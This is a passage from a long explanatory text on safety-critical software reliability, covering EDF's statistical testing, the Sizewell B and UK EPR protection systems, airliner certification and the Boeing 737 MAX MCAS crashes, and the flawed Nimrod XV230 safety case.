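EDF, which operates Britain's nuclear power stations, has used statistical testing on several pieces of equipment bought from outside suppliers. Kuball (2024) describes some of these tests in *Black Box Testing for Functional Safety*. The largest claim she reports is 1 in 100, which is modest by the standards of a reactor protection system.

One set of tests covered relays that protect the motors of gas circulators, the machines that blow coolant gas through a reactor. The relays must detect several electrical problems, including excessive current and overheating. EDF showed with high confidence that the relays' pfd was below 1 in 100, at a cost of about £50,000 to £70,000. Specifying the tests took three to six months, and running and analysing them took about six more, though the pandemic extended the project to about two years. The relays have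 since run on site for more than two years without problems.

The relay tests also show how much a reliability claim depends on the operational profile. EDF gave each of four kinds of electrical fault a weight of 25% in every operating sequence, which looks more like a judgement than measured frequencies. With the minimum of 460 tests for a 1-in-100 claim, each kind of fault would get about 115. If nearly all real demands were earth faults, only the 115 earth-fault tests would be relevant, and the 99% confidence bound would rise to about 4 in 100.

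A second case involved an alarm that detects a structural break from a sudden change in strain. It consists of a detector, which should respond when the strain changes by more than 60 units in 7 seconds, and an annunciator, which raises the alarm. EDF needed a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 100 for the pair. It had no facility for running thousands of tests on the two together, so it ran about 3,000 on each.

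The detector failed some of its tests because it missed changes that were only slightly faster than the limit. An undocumented feature rounded the time interval in its settings down to a multiple of 5 seconds, so 7 seconds would become 5. If the strain rises steadily by 10 units a second, it rises 70 units in 7 seconds, which should set off the alarm, but only 50 in 5 seconds, which does not. EDF changed the settings to allow for the rounding and ran a new set of tests, with no failures.

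A reviewer who read only the detector's documents could not have found this feature, and a tester who tried only very fast and very slow changes would have missed it. Only the fresh tests count towards a bound, because EDF had changed the settings. If the new set was as large as the first, it supports an upper bound on the detector's pfd of about 1.5 in 1,000 at 99% confidence. The alarm fails if either device fails, so the bounds add up to about 3 in 1,000 for the pair, well within the target. But the annunciator received simulated signals, not a real detector's, so the bound does not cover a mismatch between the two.

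In another case, EDF was replacing an obsolete controller for a steam pressure relief valve. The testers solved the oracle problem by comparing the new controller's behaviour with that of the old one and a computer model. They found a setting that was wrong because EDF lacked information about the controller's internal algorithm. After they corrected it, all the tests passed.

EDF does not always try to quantify reliability through testing. For the variable-speed drives of some gas circulator motors, it tested many plausible starts and restarts but did not claim they were statistically representative. Kuball says this kind of testing gives only qualitative confidence.

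Running the tests may be easier than preparing them. At a minute each, the 46,000 tests needed for a claim of 1 in 10,000 would take 32 days. ONR notes that much of the effort goes into specifying the test profile and building the equipment that feeds in the inputs, and that creating an oracle can be difficult. Every test must start with the system in an identical state, and the method works only for systems that act on demand.

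### Sizewell B's second system

These questions became pressing in Britain with Sizewell B, a nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast whose primary protection system depends on software. In October 1991 a minister told the UK Parliament that the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, ONR's predecessor, would not consent to the use of the software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. The inspectorate's published requirements were excellence of production, independent assessment of the design, and comprehensive testing from prototype to production. These closely resemble ONR's present procedure.

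Littlewood and colleagues explain that no technique of the time could prove, by analysing the software, that it met its target. The inspectorate therefore could not ask Nuclear Electric for such a proof and relied mainly on engineering evidence. The programmers followed coding rules that banned error-prone practices, and the program checked as it ran that its inputs were within the expected range and that its memory still worked. By 1998 the scrutiny of Sizewell B had become the inspectorate's yardstick for other computer-based safety systems.

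The reactor also has a secondary protection system that does not use a computer. The overall requirement for protection was a pfd of 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 10 million, which appears to contradict ONR's limit of 1 in 10,000. But the requirement applied to the two systems together. ONR gives the typical split as 10⁻³ for the primary system and 10⁻⁴ for the secondary:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷

The software therefore had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, a requirement ten times less strict than the limit. The claim made for the simpler hardware was more demanding. Showing by testing, with 99% confidence, that a single system fails no more than once in 10 million demands would take 46 million tests without a failure, or about 87 years at one test a minute.

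As with the hospital's two channels, a shared cause could account for most of the combined probability of failure. If a shared sensor or a mistake in the plant's safety analysis made both systems fail on one demand in a million, the combined pfd would be about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, eleven times worse than the requirement. Nobody measured the 10⁻⁷ figure. Its justification relied on the claim that the secondary system was simple and used only hardware, which makes it unlikely to share the software's faults.

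### Why two computers may not be enough

Littlewood and colleagues call claims of extremely high reliability "not believable" when they are based on multiplying the failure probabilities claimed for two different computer systems. If each system had a claim of 1 in 10,000, the product would be 1 in 100 million.

For example, suppose 1% of demands are difficult, perhaps because several measurements change at once. Each program fails on 1% of the difficult demands and never on the easy ones, so each has a pfd of 1 in 10,000. On any given difficult demand, the programs fail independently, so both fail on 1 in 10,000 of those demands. Since difficult demands are 1% of the total, both programs fail on 1 demand in a million. That is 100 times the 1 in 100 million found by multiplying the two pfds, even though neither program affects the other. If they shared a mistake in their specification, the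 result could be worse still.

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software says that, in general, the probability of both systems failing on demand could be anywhere between zero and that of the better system failing. Using different designs, languages and staff should reduce the overlap in their failures, but there is no precise way to guarantee independence. ONR considers the question still open despite much research. When a plant needs more protection than can be claimed for one computer system, ONR expects the backup to be a simple hardware system. It may accept two different computer systems, but only after a case-by-case analysis that includes an independent assessment of everything that could make both fail.

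### The UK EPR

The UK EPR, the British version of a reactor designed by the French companies AREVA and EDF, relies on software more heavily than Sizewell B. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini criticised the requirement that its protection system have a probability of failure on demand no worse than 10⁻⁹, which was 100 times stricter than the requirement for Sizewell B. They found it discouraging that requirements had become harder while the ability to check them had not kept pace. A single system would need 4.6 billion failure-free tests to support that figure at 99% confidence.

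The designers revised their safety report while British regulators were assessing the design. In March 2011 they added a section on how they would justify the software. Their approach followed the regulator's two legs and included statistical testing. By November 2012, AREVA NP and EDF's *PCSR* (2012), the pre-construction safety report, also had a section on a Non-Computerised Safety System. The revised design had the kind of backup that ONR expects when a plant needs more protection than one computer can provide.

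The report lists a claim of 10⁻⁴ for the main computer protection system, which is exactly ONR's limit. It lists 10⁻² for a second system, which runs on a different computer platform and also performs some automatic protection functions. Even if their failures were fully independent, the two together would reach only 10⁻⁶, so the non-computer system would have to provide a further factor of 1,000 if the requirement was still 10⁻⁹. If an assessor credited only the main computer system, that factor would rise to 100,000.

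Independent German organisations had already assessed the main system's computer platform, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had approved it in 2000 for all safety applications, including reactor protection. AREVA NP and EDF still planned to have independent specialists compare the British software with its specification and check that the compiler had translated the source code correctly. They also proposed 50,000 statistical tests on the final version. If the software passed them all, the 99% bound would be about 9 in 100,000, just inside the claim.

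They planned less work for the second system. A full analysis of its software would have taken many tens of person-years, which they did not consider reasonable for a claim of 1 in 100. Instead they proposed to review samples of the code and run 500 independent tests, slightly more than the 460 that such a claim needs. They planned no statistical tests for a display terminal in the main protection system, because it operates continuously rather than on demand, and they lowered its claim to 10⁻³. The claims would still depend on the results of the planned work.

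### The objection to putting a number on software

Some engineers think all these numbers are a mistake. Littlewood and Strigini describe practitioners they respect who are "dead set against" probabilities for design faults. These practitioners argue that nobody can estimate such probabilities properly, so a regulator who demands them wastes the developer's time and tempts everyone into self-delusion. They would have the regulator demand stronger engineering instead. The Therac-25 case shows that the danger of self-delusion is real, and the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software concedes that nobody can precisely measure the reliability of a computer-based system.

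Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty remains whether or not anyone expresses it as a number. An engineer who prefers one set of practices to another presumably thinks it will lead to fewer accidents, which is already a claim about frequency. Probabilities also let engineers state how little they know. An engineer who calculates honestly may find only weak grounds for confidence in a system before it enters service, and Littlewood and Strigini count this as a benefit of the method.

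A reliability figure can also be useful before anyone knows whether the software achieves it. Littlewood and colleagues recommend varying the software's assumed reliability to see how much the plant's overall risk changes. Suppose a dangerous fault occurs every 10 years and the operator can tolerate it going unprotected once in a million years. The protection must then have a pfd of 1 in 100,000. ONR does not allow a claim that strong for one computer, so the plant needs another protection system. If the fault occurs only once in 1,000 years, a pfd of 1 in 1,000 is enough. Engineers can learn this during design, when adding a second system is relatively cheap.

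The objectors have a stronger point about how ONR combines numbers with process evidence. ONR recommends statistical testing but does not require it for every claim, so a figure of 10⁻⁴ can rest largely on judgements, supported by little data, about how well people built and checked the software. Littlewood and Strigini find it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagree about what reliability a developer can claim for following its recommended practices. Without enough tests, 10⁻⁴ is a limit on what the company may assume, and nobody has shown that the software achieves it.

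The hardware backup makes a mistake in that judgement less dangerous. If Sizewell B's software were ten times less reliable than claimed, the probability of both systems failing on a demand would still be 1 in a million, provided that the hardware was as reliable as claimed and failed independently of the software. If the software failed on every demand, the hardware would still act on all but 1 in 10,000.

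## Airliner software: a one-in-a-billion requirement, process evidence and the Boeing 737 MAX

A reactor protection system makes a plant safe by shutting it down, and simple hardware can back it up. An airliner cannot shut down safely in mid-air, so the software that helps to fly it has to keep working until the aircraft lands. Aviation regulators also set a far harder target than the one failure in 10,000 demands that ONR will credit to a computer. A failure that would cause a crash should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can test software to that level, so manufacturers show instead that they followed an approved development process. Regulators certified the Boeing 737 MAX under this system. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function did broadly what its requirements specified.

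### Where one in a billion comes from

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies airliner designs before they can carry passengers. The manufacturer lists each system's failure conditions, meaning the ways failures could affect the aircraft and the people in it, and classifies each by severity. The FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), gives a maximum probability for each class. Severity also determines how thoroughly the manufacturer must check the software, from level E, for software that cannot affect safety, up to level A.

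| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | Software level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | D |
| Major | Significantly more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million | B |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion | A |

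The regulation requires catastrophic failure conditions to be "extremely improbable", meaning nobody expects one during the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type. One in a billion is a numerical guide to that phrase, and the FAA may accept a result up to three times higher because the calculations are imprecise.

The number began with Concorde. In the 1960s British officials put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That allowed the systems one severe accident per 10 million hours. The officials then assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally:

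10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. Rushby's *Software Verification and System Assurance* (2009) reaches the same figure from the size of a fleet. A hundred aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about 10 million hours. If all 100 failure conditions were exactly at the limit, that fleet would average one catastrophe in its lifetime. The requirement is less extreme than it sounds, because a limit ten times looser would allow about ten catastrophes.

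Under a separate rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, no matter how improbable that failure is. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988) was the guidance in force when the FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017. It told designers to assume that any one component could fail on any flight, however reliable it was, and to make sure the aircraft could still fly and land safely.

Engineers can calculate the probability that a part will fail because they have failure rates for valves, wires and sensors, but they have no such rates for mistakes in requirements, design or programming. AECL left programming errors out of its Therac-25 analysis. Aviation regulators instead ask for development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct such errors. But the calculation that a manufacturer compares with the one-in-a-billion requirement still leaves out the chance that the software is wrong.

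### Why testing cannot reach it

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out for NASA what a direct test would involve. They took a system that may fail no more than once in a billion flights of 10 hours each, or once in 10 billion hours. If the system only just met that requirement, a tester would wait a long time to see it fail once:

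| Copies under test | Average wait for one failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Butler and Finelli doubted that anyone could afford to test more than about ten copies. A single failure would also give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. Relaxing the requirement to one failure in a billion hours divides every figure by ten, but testing 10,000 copies would still take 11 years.

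Reactor protection systems are easier to test because they act rarely. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month in service would need only 16 days of testing to meet the same requirement. A flight-control computer receives about ten inputs a second. On a 10-hour flight it has 360,000 opportunities to fail, so the chance of failure on each one must be below about 1 in 360 trillion.

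Computers have become much cheaper since 1993. If 10,000 emulators each ran a program 1,000 times faster than real time, they would cover 10 billion hours in about six weeks. But testers would still face the doubts about equipment and oracles that limit long test runs for reactor software. They would also have to trust that the simulated weather, sensors and pilots behave like real ones, even in situations that arise once in billions of hours.

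### Debugging records and redundant versions

One proposed way to avoid such long tests is to extrapolate from the debugging record, because failures usually become rarer as programmers fix faults. Butler and Finelli examined data from an experiment in which one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. On the curve they fitted, each fix cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value. At that pace, the program would meet the airliner requirement after 23 fixes.

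Rare faults take a long time to find. The 23rd fault would cause a failure about once in 107 trillion inputs. At ten inputs a second, the programmers would wait about 340,000 years to discover it. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last fault would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that a trend measured on programs that fail often would continue for programs that almost never fail.

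Another idea is to have three teams write the same program separately and let the three versions vote. Suppose each version fails once in a million runs, which testers can measure. If the versions fail independently, the chance that at least two fail together is

3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 3 × 10⁻¹² per run

If the versions failed independently and the voting system ran once a second, it would fail about once in 93 million hours. A feasible test could then support an otherwise untestable claim. Without independence, the chance of failure in any given hour could be anywhere between zero and about 1%.

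In one of the experiments that contradicted independence, Knight and Leveson gave a million inputs to 27 versions of a program and found far more simultaneous failures than independence would predict. The versions failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, often enough for joint failures to be observed. Nobody could run a similar experiment on very reliable software. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures. A developer who concluded that the versions were independent would overstate the system's reliability about 300-fold.

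Butler and Finelli saw two options, neither of which appealed to them. Regulators could relax the requirement to a level that people can measure, or give up on measuring it.

### What DO-178C accepts instead

Regulators chose not to require the measurement. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may suit simple systems, but that complex ones have too many possible states to test. For those, a manufacturer may rely on development assurance. The usual guide for software is DO-178C, which replaced DO-178B. It consists largely of objectives, and more of them apply when the software could cause more serious harm. Under DO-178B, Rushby counts 66 objectives for level A software, 65 for level B, 57 for level C and 28 for level D. DO-178C kept the same levels.

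For many of the objectives, the developer traces each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and traces each piece of code back to a requirement. A reviewer can then find requirements that nobody implemented and code that nobody asked for. At the higher levels, certain checks also need independence, meaning that someone other than the author must carry them out. That person can work for the same company, whereas ONR wants a team independent of the supplier.

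Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Suppose a program should move a control surface when three conditions all hold: the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the nose is too high. Level B requires decision coverage, meaning tests in which the program moves the surface and tests in which it does not. Two tests can achieve that, one where all three conditions hold and one where none does. If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the program would still pass both tests.

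Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. That takes four tests here, one with all three conditions true and three with just one condition false, a different one each time. The program that uses "or" would fail the last three because it would move the surface when it should not.

MC/DC is therefore good at finding certain mistakes. But the four tests do not reflect how often each condition occurs in flight, so they cannot provide a failure rate. They also do not check whether the instrument that reports the position of the nose is working. Rushby finds the link between objectives and probabilities puzzling. Moving from level C to level B adds eight objectives and moving from B to A adds only one, MC/DC, yet each move lowers the tolerable probability of failure by a factor of 100.

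### Does the process justify the target?

Littlewood and Strigini made the best-known criticism of this arrangement. In their summary of the thinking behind DO-178B, regulators require a very low failure probability, recognise that nobody can prove it, and therefore adopt "some other, insufficient method of certification". Some people called this summary a caricature, but Littlewood and Strigini also suggested honest alternatives. Regulators could keep such software out of aircraft, or permit it while admitting limited confidence in it. They could also set a weaker requirement for the first years of service and defend it as a political judgement about acceptable risk.

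When they returned to the subject in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini thought their basic message was still valid. Tools for proving things about software had improved, but nobody was recording how often "proved" properties later turned out to be false. They also noticed people citing their arguments to defend DO-178B, reasoning that regulators are right to certify aircraft without demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours, since nobody can demonstrate it. This does not follow, because the impossibility of one kind of evidence gives no reason to think that another kind is good enough.

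Airliners' record in service is better support. The FAA has kept the Concorde-era numbers because it considers the safety achieved with them acceptable. In 1993 Butler and Finelli predicted increasingly frequent disasters without major changes to the methods for life-critical software, but fatal airliner accidents per flight have fallen since then.

If a fleet flies 10 million hours without a catastrophic system failure, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper bound of 3 in 10 million hours on the combined rate of such failures. The target for all 100 failure conditions combined is 1 in 10 million hours, so a service record can come close to confirming it. But the evidence arrives only at the end of the fleet's life, and it covers only the systems the fleet had. Earlier 737s had an extensive service record, but they lacked the function that contributed to the MAX crashes.

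A more theoretical defence treats process evidence as grounds for believing that software is probably free of faults. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, report that people who approve life-critical software already think this way. They see an extra check as raising the chance that no dangerous fault remains, but do not connect it with a particular failure rate.

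Bertolino and Strigini illustrate the difference with 400 airliners that each make 300 flights a year for 30 years, or 3.6 million flights in all. If a critical system fails once in 10 million flights, the fleet has only a 70% chance of avoiding any failure. Suppose instead that the assessor has good reason to be 90% sure that the software contains no dangerous fault. Software without faults never fails, so the fleet has at least a 90% chance of avoiding failure, however long it flies. Rushby expresses the idea as an inequality:

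P(software fails) ≤ P(software is imperfect)

This is the best argument for DO-178C, because tracing, reviews and coverage are attempts to remove every fault. But it changes the claim from a failure rate to a probability that the software is perfect. An assessor who is 90% sure that software is perfect has not shown that it fails less than once in a billion hours. There is still a 10% chance that it is imperfect, and then it could fail on its first flight, as the Ariane 5 guidance software did. Realistic testing is still needed to rule out software that bad.

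The 90% figure also needs evidence to support it. Ideally, an assessor would know how many similar programs the same process had produced and how many of them proved faultless. Bertolino and Strigini found in 1998 that nobody was collecting such statistics. They thought claims of perfection were most plausible for very simple functions, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold.

Even a simple function can have the wrong requirements. A program is correct if it meets its requirements, but Rushby calls it perfect only if the requirements are also right. He believed wrong requirements were the main source of failure in safety-critical systems.

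### How MCAS brought down two aircraft

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. This made the nose rise too readily at high angles of attack, when the wing meets the oncoming air steeply. Boeing added the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a software function that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when the flaps were up, the autopilot was off and a sensor indicated a high angle of attack.

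The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, this is what happened on Lion Air Flight 610 from Jakarta:

1. Maintenance staff had installed a replacement sensor that, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), was not properly calibrated. It reported an angle of attack much higher than the real one.
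2. After take-off the pilots raised the flaps. All three conditions now appeared to hold, and MCAS pushed the nose down.
3. The pilots raised the nose with switches on their control columns. This reset MCAS, which used the same false reading a few seconds later and pushed the nose down again.
4. The cycle repeated many times, while the bad sensor also set off other warnings in the cockpit. Eventually the pilots lost control.

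The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 another false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX.

MCAS did this without a coding error. It received a high reading and responded as designed. The four MC/DC tests described above would not have revealed the danger, because they check how the program responds to a reading, not whether the reading is correct.

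### One assumption about pilots

Before certification, Boeing classified a mistaken MCAS activation in normal flight as major, two classes below catastrophic. Boeing followed FAA guidance that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. The Lion Air pilots took longer. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, concluded in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that the assumptions about pilots were incorrect and inconsistent with a classification of major.

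If Boeing had classified the condition as catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited it from depending on one sensor, however reliable. The FAA also expects a detailed safety analysis, usually including numbers, for hazardous and catastrophic conditions, but may accept a qualitative assessment for major ones.

The tolerable failure rate also differs by a factor of 10,000. A major failure condition may occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, so Rushby's fleet of 100 aircraft, which flies 300,000 hours a year, could have three a year. If crews failed to recover from one in ten, the fleet would lose an aircraft about every three years. To keep crashes below one in a billion hours, crews would have to recover from all but one in 10,000 of these failures.

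Nobody had shown that crews could do that. The FAA does not think anyone can usefully estimate the probability of crew errors. If the warnings are recognisable and the workload is not excessive, a manufacturer may assume that the crew will always respond successfully, even in an analysis that otherwise uses probabilities as small as one in a billion.

In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, expressed concern that the pilots in both crashes had not responded as Boeing's hazard assessments assumed. It also criticised the FAA's guidance for allowing such assumptions without clear direction on what happens when pilots face several alerts at once. A company could test how its pilots react to an unexpected stabiliser movement and still learn little about how they would react to it amid stall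 and airspeed warnings.

Boeing's assumption had some basis. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew had encountered the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, and landed safely. But of the three crews known to have faced a false MCAS activation, two crashed. Three cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, and they came to light because of the crashes, but they are very hard to reconcile with crews failing only once in 10,000 times.

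Boeing also made MCAS more powerful during development. The original version was meant for unusual manoeuvres at high speed and could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests revealed a similar handling problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to cover it and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The function that entered service was more dangerous than the one Boeing had assessed. KNKT found that the simulator tests behind the hazard classification had never included a full movement of 2.5 degrees. Boeing also had not considered repeated activations, which could move the stabiliser further each time unless the pilots fully reversed them.

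Besides the problems with MCAS and its certification, KNKT investigators found that Lion Air's maintenance crews had missed the miscalibrated sensor, although the aircraft had been hard to control on its previous flight, according to The Phnom Penh Post. But Boeing and the FAA also bear some responsibility for the pilots' difficulty, because neither the flight manual nor the crew's training included information about MCAS.

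In its review of the MAX, the FAA (2021) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue and repeated MCAS commands as the second. Boeing changed the software to compare readings from both sensors and not activate MCAS if they differ substantially. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overpower it by pulling on the control column. These changes limit how a false reading can affect the aircraft, so safety depends less on how quickly the pilots recognise the problem.

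### Who checked Boeing's analysis

Under a scheme called organization designation authorization, the FAA lets selected employees of an airliner's manufacturer approve parts of the design on its behalf. The FAA decides which parts to delegate and which to review with its own staff. Delegation is practical because a modern airliner needs a very large number of approvals and the manufacturer's engineers know the design best. But those engineers answer to the company whose work they approve, so their approval is not independent.

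After the crashes, the FAA asked an international panel to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. The panel, called the Joint Authorities Technical Review, included regulators from Australia, Brazil, Canada, China and Europe, as well as experts from NASA. It published its findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019), the panel concluded that the FAA could not have properly assessed Boeing's plans for certifying MCAS because the agency knew too little about how MCAS worked and had only "limited involvement" in overseeing it.

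Boeing shares responsibility for what the FAA did not know. Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) reported the panel's finding that the company had not adequately briefed regulators about MCAS. Delegation makes such omissions more serious, because the FAA relies partly on the manufacturer's information to decide what to review itself. If the manufacturer describes a dangerous function as a modest one, the FAA may delegate work that it ought to keep.

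The panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the MAX and that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of its employees who held FAA authority, Insurance Journal (2019) reports. Hiring more FAA specialists would help with the shortage, but it would do less for a Boeing engineer who had to choose between delaying an approval and displeasing a manager.

### The 2020 act and the 2024 rule

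Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The act requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. It also lets the FAA approve or reject the individual employees who act on its behalf, and provides for fines against supervisors who interfere with their work. Section 115 required the FAA to emphasise clear documentation of failure modes and how quickly pilots respond to them.

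The FAA carried out that last instruction in its 2024 guidance. A manufacturer that relies on pilots to deal with a failure should now verify that the warnings appear in all the relevant conditions and that pilots will recognise them and can reasonably be expected to act in time. It should consult pilots and human-factors specialists, and in complex situations it may need to confirm their conclusions in a simulator or in flight. It should also work out what happens if the crew responds late or not at all. If the crew may not cope, the manufacturer has to change the task or the system. These steps address the assumption about pilots' responses that failed on the MAX.

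The FAA issued the guidance alongside a new regulation, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect on 26 September 2024. The regulation is mainly about latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. For instance, a backup valve might jam months before the main valve fails, leaving the crew with neither. The previous regulations did not prevent the FAA from certifying an aircraft on which a hidden failure and one more failure could together cause a catastrophe. Designers must now eliminate such combinations where practical and limit the remaining risk. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the backup has already failed unnoticed, the main component may fail no more than about once in a million hours:

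10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Most of this regulation originated before the MAX crashes. Industry and government working groups began studying the subject in the 1990s and made joint recommendations in 2010, and the European regulator adopted its version in January 2020. MCAS could become dangerous after a single failure, without a second, hidden one.

An older NTSB recommendation, from 2014, relates more closely to what went wrong. The NTSB asked the FAA to make sure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments of new technology. The FAA cites the 2024 guidance as its response, which came seven years after it approved the MAX. The guidance is voluntary, and a manufacturer may propose another way to comply with the regulation.

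## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case that missed the hazard

Airliner manufacturers win approval for their software largely by showing that they followed an approved process. In several other dangerous industries, British regulators ask for a safety case, in which the operator argues from evidence that its system is acceptably safe. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) has required safety cases for military aircraft since September 2002, and by 2005 it had one for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The safety case listed the fire hazard that destroyed the aircraft, but nobody had assessed that hazard properly.

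### Why Britain moved from rules to arguments

Until the 1970s, British law dealt with workplace safety mainly through detailed rules for particular industries. Officials usually wrote these rules after accidents, and each rule prescribed a specific solution. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from the MOD's aviation regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, explains that keeping such rules up to date with technology was impractical. A rule can also be a poor fit for a particular site. For example, a rule requiring a fire extinguisher every 20 metres takes no account of what might burn there.

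In 1970 the government appointed Lord Robens to lead a review. The review led to the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which set general goals and left companies to decide how to meet them. The act did not require safety cases, but companies in high-risk industries increasingly used them to show they had met the goals. Nuclear operators already had to produce them under a 1965 act.

Offshore oil followed after an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, saw a safety case as a way for the operator to show itself that its activities were safe, and as part of a continuing discussion with the regulator. Safety cases became compulsory offshore in 1992. There is good reason to make the operator write the case, because it knows its plant better than any official does, but it also has the most to lose if the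 case fails to show that the plant is safe.

Prescriptive rules did not disappear. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, points out that regulators often use both kinds of requirement together.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case has a top-level claim, usually broken down into smaller ones, and evidence for each. It also includes an argument for why the evidence supports the claims, and the context, meaning where and how people will use the system. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, observed that authors often neglect the argument, collecting a lot of evidence but leaving the reader to work out what it proves.

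Suppose a hospital has two operating theatres and a diesel generator for power cuts. Its top-level claim is that a power cut of up to eight hours will not harm a patient in either theatre. Three smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Life-support machines keep running until the generator takes over | Their batteries last an hour, and the generator needs 15 seconds | Battery tests |
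| The generator restores power to the theatres within 15 seconds | It has started on time in every monthly test | A log of 60 tests over five years |
| The generator can run for eight hours | A full tank lasts 12 hours at full load | Measured fuel consumption and weekly tank checks |

The context is two theatres and a power cut of at most eight hours. If the hospital opens a third theatre, the generator will burn more fuel, and someone must check the last claim again.

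Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who investigated the loss of XV230, compared a safety case to a legal case, but without the presumption of innocence. The operator has to prove that the system is safe.

### How the fire started

Haddon-Cave published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the fire to three design changes. In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried very hot air. About ten years later British Aerospace added an air-conditioning unit, which drew hot air through the duct during flight. In about 1989 British Aerospace permanently fitted mid-air refuelling equipment.

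During refuelling on the day of the accident, fuel most probably overflowed through a valve, ran back along the fuselage and seeped into a compartment that contained the duct. The second most likely source was a leak from a coupling between fuel pipes. Haddon-Cave (2017) said in a speech that the crew had no chance of controlling the fire because they could not reach that part of the aircraft.

The Military Aviation Authority thinks it at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft failed. In that case, the valve released excess fuel and the duct carried hot air, as their designers intended. An engineer who added up component failure rates could therefore have missed the danger, which was that fuel from the valve could reach the duct.

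### What the safety case got wrong

BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, and an MOD project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. The work ran from 2001 to 2005.

BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open", many with only a vague recommendation for further work, and 30% "Unclassified". The fire hazard from the duct, number H73, was both. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems deliberately did not tell the MOD how many hazards remained open or unclassified, and gave the impression at handover meetings in 2004 that the work was complete.

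The MOD's project team had put a relatively junior person in charge, did not read the reports carefully, and later classified H73 as "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's former leader told the inquest that they had graded an explosion in the compartment as "improbable" and should have graded it higher. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it applied its own procedures and apologised unreservedly.

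The safety case also contained plain errors of fact about the fire risk:

| Statement in the safety case | What was true |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | The compartment had neither |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside it | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and did not cover the whole duct |
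| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight on operational aircraft by 2006 |

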